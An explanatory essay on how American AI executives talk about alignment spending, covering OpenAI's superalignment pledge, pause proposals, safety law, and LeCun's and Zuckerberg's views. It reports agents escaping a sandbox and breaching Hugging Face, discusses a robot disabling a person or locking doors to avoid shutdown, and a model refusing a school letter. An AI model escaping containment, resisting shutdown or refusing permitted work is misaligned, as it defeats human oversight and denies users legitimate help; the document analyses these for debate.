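# American AI executives who reject talk of spending on alignment

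## What companies say about spending on alignment, and who declines to say it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Since 2023, several American AI companies have said publicly that they devote money, staff or computing power to this work, and have cited this as a reason to trust them. Other prominent Americans in the industry do not talk this way. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks fears that AI will cause human extinction are mistaken. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to people making such warnings, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI have their own accounts of what makes AI safe. Their views are relevant to the claim, common among commentators, that American AI executives worry publicly about alignment and Chinese ones do not.

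Some other terms in the debate are easy to confuse. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best human experts at almost all intellectual tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Control can fail on a small scale without leading to either outcome. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. People who fear extinction worry about the same kind of failure in a system too capable for anyone to stop.

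### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

OpenAI made the best-known promise of alignment spending in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to learn within four years how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that the company did not yet have a way to steer such a system.

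OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then run it at enormous scale. It would train that system partly by having other AI systems judge its work, and would search the system's behaviour and internal workings for faults. It would then test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. The plan depended on computing power, or "compute", and the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

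Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike publicly made part of the same complaint, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported, but one said it had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew's summary, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

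The 20% pledge was also vague. It covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total with every new data centre. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or most of it at the end. OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, so it could in principle have counted work done elsewhere in the company. Without an agreed way of counting, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the promise even while the team existed. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

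### What the companies said about spending in 2026

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has gone furthest in making safety part of its public identity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the strategy as a "race to the top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because recruits and customers reward them. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. His sister and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, wrote in her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and offered the report as "concrete proof".

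In September 2026 Anthropic proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that companies let the public track how they allocate compute, and it gave a snapshot of its own allocation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, while research driven by AI systems took about 12%. Anthropic cautioned, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not directly measure total effort. The caveat is fair, since much alignment work consists of people reading transcripts and designing experiments. Still, the figure covers a single week, is the company's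 own estimate, and seems a little low for "a substantial fraction".

OpenAI had given another 20% figure the month before. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. This figure matches the 2023 pledge only by coincidence, because it refers to compute used to supervise today's models, whereas OpenAI had pledged the earlier 20% to research on controlling future ones.

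The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed rules setting minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and asked whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or capability research. In the model, taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research, with the extra work concentrated early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more hopeful starting assumption. Gan chose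 the starting probabilities, and the size of the benefit depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be.

### Support for a slowdown, with conditions

By 2026 the same companies were also saying they might accept slower progress. In June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. They wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Within days of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause too.

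The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sets out demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. In a remark that Downes (2026) quotes in his commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic said it would not stop alone because a pause by one company would only change who is in front.

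Earlier pledges depended less on what rivals did. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the panel's judgements of quality with care, but it matters less when the question is whether a company changed the wording of a published pledge.

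In the autumn, Amodei moved from endorsing an option to proposing a pace for AI development. His September essay asked first for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then for coordination among companies in democracies, and finally for coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with what his company said in June, unless the company was describing a world in which China and every major rival had already agreed.

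Anthropic did slow its own work somewhat. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurdly small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, which would make the total wait 84 days.

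OpenAI answered within hours, on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase, and the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The proposal still depends on agreement among competitors, and Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned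 AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace.

### Safety frameworks, model cards and the law

Speeches and essays bind nobody. Companies make more definite commitments in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published rules for finding severe risks in its models and deciding whether to release them. The Future of Life Institute grades such frameworks on four parts:

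- risk identification, or which dangers the company looks for, such as help with biological weapons;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how it measures them and what result counts as too dangerous;
- risk treatment, or what safeguards it applies when a model reaches that level;
- risk governance, or who inside the company decides and who checks the decision.

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

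A model card, which some companies call a system card, is a report published with a particular model that describes how the company tested it and what the tests found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes an audit of the model's behaviour over 3,200 sessions and records the decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy that cleared the release. An outsider can use a company's policy and model card to compare what it said it would do with what it did.

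California requires some of this by law. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, but they choose their own danger thresholds. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic (2026) recommended in June that any wider rules use California's definition of catastrophic risk.

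The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, to seek outside evaluation in many cases, and to report serious incidents. Neither the Californian law nor the European code sets a minimum share of money, staff or compute for alignment, so a company can comply with both without publicly disclosing what it spends.

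### Three ways of rejecting the talk

An executive's silence about alignment spending is poor evidence of how much the company spends, since the executive may simply have other things to discuss. Outright rejection takes three forms. Some people deny that AI will cause extinction or escape human control. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) pairs Amodei's warnings with Huang, who calls them nonsense. Others use the word "safety" to mean something other than alignment. Musk ties it to an AI's devotion to truth, and Zuckerberg to markets and a balance of power. Companies can also disclose little, by publishing their frameworks and model cards late, with little detail or not at all.

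An executive's public view of AI risk may not match the company's work on safety. Musk has warned for years that AI might destroy humanity, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, xAI. Meta published its first safety framework in early 2025, while LeCun, who worked there, was dismissing fears of extinction.

Observers usually contrast American AI executives, who warn of existential risk and advertise their alignment work, with Chinese executives, who do neither. One explanation is that national culture shapes what executives will say, through each country's habits of public argument, ideas about technology and relations between business and the state. Another is that a few unusual firms, chiefly Anthropic and to a lesser degree OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made concern about AI risk part of their identity, and observers took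 them to represent the whole country. If national culture is the cause, the leaders of Meta, Nvidia and xAI should sound more like Amodei than like the heads of DeepSeek or Alibaba, whereas the second explanation implies that they should sound much like their Chinese counterparts.

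## Yann LeCun's case that extinction fears are mistaken

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity. LeCun thinks they are wrong and has argued so publicly since at least 2019.

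### From "preposterous" to "zero concerns"

In June 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in Paris that it was "just preposterous" to think people would create a superintelligence by accident and lose control of it before they noticed (Kahn, 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*). The headline of Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, suggests that many business leaders were more worried. According to TechSpot, LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S."

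LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after roughly 12 years and founded AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes the company as a $1.03 billion wager against large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. AMI Labs builds world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and plans to sell them to industry.

LeCun kept his views after leaving Meta. In an interview *Fortune* published on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, slightly misapplies the phrase "zero concerns", which he used in the interview about the year's incidents involving rogue AI agents. On 12 October, in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems were not smart enough to control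 people, according to 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun's case starts from the claim that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this claim in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They wrote that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct and that intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise within their groups, so people assume that intelligence and the wish to dominate always go together. AI systems did not evolve, they argued, and will have no survival instinct unless somebody builds it in.

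LeCun's favourite example is the orangutan. He considers it almost as smart as a human, but it lives mostly alone and has no need for power over others. When he used the example in a January 2024 interview with TIME, the interviewer replied that this was why humans, not orangutans, were the dominant species.

A more serious objection is that an AI could seek power without any wish for it. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, because both help it reach the goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. LeCun, Zador, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued about it under LeCun's Facebook post announcing the 2019 article. The exchange is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

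Russell's example was a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and a person nearby has a 10% chance of switching the robot off on the way. The robot can press a button that disables the person.

- If it leaves the person alone, its expected score is 0.9.
- If it presses the button first, its expected score is 1.

A robot that maximises its expected score will press the button even if the chance of being switched off is one in a million, because nothing else counts towards its score. It will do so without any fear of death or dislike of people.

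LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it a goal with no safeguards. He argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would build safeguards into the objective from the start and keep a way to add more when something went wrong. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power.

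The safeguards work in the simple case. If the designers subtract 5 points for disabling a person, pressing the button scores −4 and the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach its switch, it still scores 1, because the designers did not think to penalise that. If they add a penalty for locking doors, the robot may find something else they left out. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such conditions for anyone to list. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

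LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, once chose what to show people by maximising clicks, but had stopped several years earlier. Russell then said this proved his point, because a capable company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun saw nothing unusual in this, because Facebook had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective, as societies do when they revise laws.

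By the end of the exchange, the participants agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. But he did not think anyone was likely to accidentally build a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk to human survival.

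LeCun is probably right that AI has no built-in urge to rule, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on one. The important question is whether people can specify good objectives and correct bad ones in time, and LeCun's answer relies on the design of future systems and the competence of the people who build them.

### What language models lack

LeCun also thinks that today's AI is too limited to lead to anything dangerous. He told TIME in 2024 that language models do not understand the physical world, lack the working memory that people use in long reasoning, and cannot plan anything unlike what was in their training data.

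LeCun supported this by comparing a large model's training data with what a child sees. The model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, at about two bytes each, for a total of 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which makes roughly 10^15 bytes, or some 50 times as much. The interviewer objected that text contains the history of human knowledge, while a small child's eyes take in only basic facts about objects and space. LeCun replied that most human knowledge never gets into text. The calculation shows how much a child sees, but gives little indication of how much the child or the model learns from each byte.

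His forecasts have been poor. In June 2023 he predicted that the field would almost completely abandon language models within a few years. Three years later he complained at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that every laboratory was working on them. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he called this a monoculture and said its believers "took the pill" and became hypnotised.

LeCun's claims about what AI can do have a mixed record. As of late 2026, agents built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires planning and keeping track of a long series of steps. AI has also solved open problems in mathematics. LeCun has acknowledged some of this. At VivaTech he called language models superhuman at translation and some coding, and in Seoul he said that current AI replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics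 and software development.

Those are large exceptions, because companies build AI out of mathematics and software. A system that can plan and write code can also break into computers, whether or not it knows what happens when a cup falls off a table. LeCun's doubts are more convincing about robots. He said in Seoul that they will need a new kind of AI that can predict what comes next and do things nobody trained it to do, and progress in coding does not show that he is wrong about that. But his case against extinction fears requires that the gap in what language models understand keep them from becoming dangerous, and skill with computers may be enough for serious harm.

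LeCun's statements about controlling language models are also hard to reconcile. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from early 2024, he agreed with people who say that these models are not controllable. In a later Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design and contrasted them with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning, or extra training on chosen examples. In Seoul, however, he offered fine-tuning as a reason not to worry, because it can stop a model from giving dangerous answers. Perhaps he meant only that fine-tuning is good enough for a chatbot. But companies now give language models long tasks and access to other computers, and by his own account these models lack the safety he expects from later systems.

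### Guardrails as part of the machine

LeCun calls his alternative "objective-driven AI". The design appears in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), and works roughly as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a series of actions.
3. A world model predicts what those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module gives the predicted result a single number, which is higher the worse the result.
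5. The actor changes the plan until the expected cost is as low as it can make it, takes the first action, and the process starts again.

Part of the cost is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. Another part, the critic, learns to predict the future hard-wired cost. Guardrails are terms in the cost, so a plan that breaks one should get a high cost before the machine acts on it. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes LeCun's examples, which include obedience to humans, empathy, and a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

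Steve Byrnes, who works full time on AI alignment, thinks LeCun's design leaves out the hard part of the problem. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he examines LeCun's longer position paper on the design, which suggests hard-wiring drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. He argues that each drive gives the machine a reason to seek power. A robot that dislikes a low battery, for instance, does better if it controls its own electricity supply than if it depends on people to recharge it.

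The paper also proposes drives meant to make the machine kind, such as pleasure at seeing people happy. Byrnes asks how anyone would program that. One way would be to have people rate videos by how happy the humans in them look, train a network to reproduce those ratings, and freeze it inside the cost module. The machine would then pursue whatever the network scores highly, which might include keeping people drugged and grateful, or making strange videos that the network wrongly scores as happy. A planner good enough to be useful would also be good at finding such errors, and its plans could take it into situations far from the labelled examples.

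LeCun generally answers such worries by comparing the design of AI guardrails to the design of laws, which people have done for millennia. He argues that guardrails should be easier to design because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly, but not a person's. In the 2019 debate he added that if AI became too clever for people to set its objectives, equally powerful AI could set them. He compared this to a method in which one neural network evaluates another's output. Bengio replied that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that a network trained against one fixed evaluator learns to produce a single kind of output that scores well.

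LeCun's texts are also inconsistent on whether anyone should be able to change the objectives. In 2019 he said that people must be able to update them whenever bad effects appear. In his position paper, he says that the hard-wired cost must be closed to learning and to outside modification, so that the machine cannot drift towards bad behaviour. He may mean that the machine cannot change its own cost while it runs, and that engineers can change it between versions. But then instrumental convergence is a problem again, because a machine that plans ahead to minimise its present cost has a reason to avoid being given a different one.

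Hinton thinks it is a mistake to try to keep AI obedient. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people would not be able to keep superintelligent machines subservient, and that researchers should try to give them something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years. Both think protective drives must be built in, but they disagree about whether obedience can be one of them. Neither has explained in detail how to build a machine that cares about people.

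### Aircraft and second chances

LeCun does not claim that anybody knows how to make superintelligence safe yet. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that there would be no mathematical proof of safety, that some guardrails would turn out to be wrong, and that engineers would then correct them. He compares the process to the development of jet aircraft, which engineers made extremely safe through decades of careful work. In 2023 he said that asking about the safety of superintelligence was like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which nobody had yet invented.

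The comparison leaves out the people who died during those decades. When LeCun used it in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, the editors added a note that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could recover from those mistakes because each crash left plenty of people alive to investigate it. People who fear extinction worry about a first serious mistake that leaves nobody able to try again.

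LeCun expects AI to progress gradually rather than in one sudden leap. He predicts that machines will be as clever as a cat or a parrot long before they are as clever as a person, and that engineers will improve the guardrails at each stage. He also expects many groups to build AI, so that if one system goes rogue, the well-behaved systems will stop it. On a podcast, he described this as "My smart AI police against your rogue AI".

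Both parts of this reply have problems. Bengio pointed out in 2019 that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react, so success with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. The TIME interviewer observed in 2024 that real police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That may have been true, but comparing AI to something he considered dangerous does little to support making powerful AI widely available.

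LeCun also said in 2019 that existential threats have to be designed as such. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Many people consider it at least close to an existential threat, but nobody designed it. It came from companies pursuing profit, and people understood the danger decades before they did much about it.

Gradual correction could still work, and the history of engineering gives LeCun some reason for confidence. But it requires developers to test their systems properly before giving them power. In 2023 he was sure they would, because he thought people were "not stupid enough" to release powerful systems without thoroughly testing them in sandboxes.

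### The rogue agents of 2026

In 2026 the sandboxes failed. In that year's best-known rogue-agent incident, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face without a person directing them.

LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun* (Edwards, 2026), a second *Fortune* article, reports that he said the same of Dario Amodei. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the breach.

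This explanation has considerable strengths. A properly sealed test environment would have contained the agents, and the breach can be explained without assuming that they had a grudge against Hugging Face or wanted freedom. It also fits LeCun's view that people learn from failures, since OpenAI tightened its monitoring afterwards.

People who worry about loss of control can accept almost all of this argument and still be alarmed. Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what people ask of it. On this reading, the leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they went on into another company's systems, which OpenAI had not intended. If breaking out helped the agents complete their task, the incident is a mild case of instrumental convergence, and the danger will grow as agents get better at finding weaknesses. Better sandboxes would help for a while, but people would have to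 keep improving them to hold systems that may eventually understand computer security better than their builders do.

The breach alone cannot show which reading is right, because both predict that a capable agent with a hacking task and a weak sandbox will get out. The two readings could be told apart if agents kept getting around well-built barriers, or if agents stopped causing trouble once companies improved their security.

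In 2019 LeCun said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards, and in 2023 he trusted developers to test their systems in sandboxes. By 2026 he was saying that the leading developers build bad sandboxes and do not understand security. If he is right about them, one of his main reasons for expecting safety is gone. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about security that week and gave it as one of the main reasons AI might cause "great harm to the world".

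Like LeCun, the machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan was unmoved by the events. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was a science-fiction term and that letting such talk dominate public debate was very harmful. He described many of the young people who worry about it as naive and inexperienced in building real products. That may be true of some of them, but it does not apply to Hinton or Bengio.

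### The charge of a hidden agenda

LeCun often attributes the warnings to the motives of the people who give them. In 2023 he said that companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft backed licences for large AI models to suppress competition from open-source models and poorer start-ups. Economists call this regulatory capture. At VivaTech in 2026 he accused Anthropic and companies like it of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He likened people who would block AI on safety grounds to the authorities who resisted the printing press, and thought it arrogant to believe that only a few people can be trusted to control AI.

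He also blames effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has emphasized the risks of AI. Many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", he told Forlini, and he described the movement as "super toxic" and its followers in the laboratories as paranoid. He called Amodei "completely deluded". As evidence, he noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder aligned with effective altruism. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, though he and several of Anthropic's founders have been sympathetic to the movement's ideas and have attended its events. Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views.

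These accusations do not fit together well, because a deluded person believes his own warnings, while someone who warns of extinction to hold back competitors need not. Kahn describes the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 distinction between "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the rules that the Baptists demand. One company could employ both, but LeCun has made both charges against Anthropic without saying which applies to whom. Capacity reports that he also told Axios that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He told *Fortune* that their talk of AI killing everyone is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar accusation from Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, who said in September 2026 that the people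 giving such warnings must have "ulterior reasons".

LeCun's suspicion of his rivals' commercial motives is partly reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and would gain if governments restricted open ones. But LeCun has had commercial interests too. When he accused rivals of trying to suppress open source, he worked for the largest American company that gave its models away, and he now runs a company that will do better if investors lose faith in language models. A motive is a good reason to check someone's claims more carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the coffee robot argument is correct.

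His fellow prize-winners, Hinton and Bengio, are harder to explain this way. Hinton left Google after more than a decade to speak more freely about AI's risks, and Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. In 2023 LeCun suggested that they suffered from a failure of imagination. He told TIME that year that Hinton overrated language models and had then wrongly concluded that a more intelligent being would want to take over.

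Hinton's view of AI motives is almost the opposite of LeCun's. He said, in remarks that Fortune (2025) reported, that a superintelligent AI would have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control. He was still warning of extinction on Canadian radio in February 2026, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). Bengio, who has spent years saying that nobody should assume a solution will arrive in time, has moved a little closer to LeCun's long-held view that this is an engineering problem with a solution. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", though he still fears that advanced AI could deceive people and try to preserve itself.

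### How far he spoke for Meta

LeCun led research at Meta and did not run product safety or decide which models the company released, though his title made his opinions sound like company policy. Meta presented his scientific ideas as its own, calling them "our research vision" in a 2022 article on his design. He acknowledged to TIME in 2023 that working there influenced his opinions "to some extent", but said it also let him see that people's motives were better than outsiders assumed.

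LeCun's influence at Meta was greatest over whether to give its models away. GZERO Media writes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sided with him over releasing the first LLaMA model in February 2023. Before the release of Llama 2 that July, Meta's leaders argued every week about whether to make it open. LeCun said at VivaTech that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pressed hard for release, and that Zuckerberg eventually agreed. TIME credited Meta's open releases to LeCun's "spiritual leadership", a fairly good description, since he could persuade Zuckerberg but couldn't make the decision himself. Zuckerberg also has his own case for openness, based on markets and a balance of power.

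By 2025 he was persuading fewer people. Zuckerberg set up a new group, TBD Lab, between LeCun's research laboratory and the team that built Llama, and it drew the researchers into short-term product work. There was also talk of restricting what they could publish. LeCun gave both as reasons for leaving, though he says he is still on good terms with Zuckerberg. Meta has since become much less open with its models.

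LeCun's remarks about extinction are good evidence that a leading scientist at an American company could publicly ridicule the fear for years and keep his job, but weaker evidence of what Meta's management believed. He is also an awkward example of an American executive, since he is French and *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes his company, AMI Labs, as a Paris company. Zuckerberg, who is American and controls Meta, is a better test of whether American AI executives share Amodei's fears.

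## Mark Zuckerberg's case for leaving safety to markets and a balance of power

Unlike LeCun, Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, does not call the fear of losing control of AI a mistake. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay that Meta published on 10 August 2026, he lists human control of superintelligence among his concerns and discusses existential risk at some length. He disagrees with the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI about the remedy. They favour coordination among the top developers and limits on access to the most dangerous models, while he thinks concentrated control is the greater danger. He would give superintelligence to everyone and rely on customers, courts and competing AI systems to keep it safe.

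### A return to openness, with fewer reservations

Zuckerberg has argued for open models for years, but he used to add a warning. In 2024 he called open source necessary for a good AI future, though he said on a podcast that it might stop being safe after a big enough jump in capability (Fortune, 2025). His July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, proposed giving each person an AI that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals. He wrote that rivals, by contrast, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole. He also expected "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened.

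By then Meta had begun to favour models it could keep private and charge for, as Griffin and Wagner (2026) report in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. The August essay partly reversed this shift. On the same day Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised that within weeks it would open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model. The essay does not repeat the 2025 warning about choosing carefully what to open.

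On 15 September Zuckerberg posted a shorter text on X. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) describes it as an apparent break with other AI leaders, who had been calling for a slower pace. Zuckerberg (2026) gave five reasons why a lab can act safely without waiting for its rivals:

- People will not use agents that ignore what they ask, so a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind.
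- Labs face significant liability if their models cause harm.
- A lab can delay a product on its own, as Meta did with Muse, an AI agent that sends emails, books travel and does other errands for its user.
- A lab can bring in independent evaluators, as Meta already does "in several areas".
- A lab can commit most of its computing power to serving people instead of to recursive self-improvement, as he says Meta has done.

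Zuckerberg values alignment and predicts that trust and alignment will soon distinguish agents from one another more than anything else. But he treats alignment as a quality of the product, like speed or price, that competition will improve without a collective slowdown.

### An agent that does what its user asks

Zuckerberg uses "alignment" more narrowly than most researchers do. In the August essay he defines it as making an agent share its user's goals and values instead of its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He complains that most labs use alignment to enforce one set of values on everybody. His example is an unnamed leading model that refused to help with a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

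Zuckerberg also argues that a single superintelligence could not be benevolent to everyone, however long engineers worked on it. People disagree about what matters and their interests conflict, so it would have to put some people's values above others'. This is a reasonable objection to letting one company's opinions govern everyone's AI.

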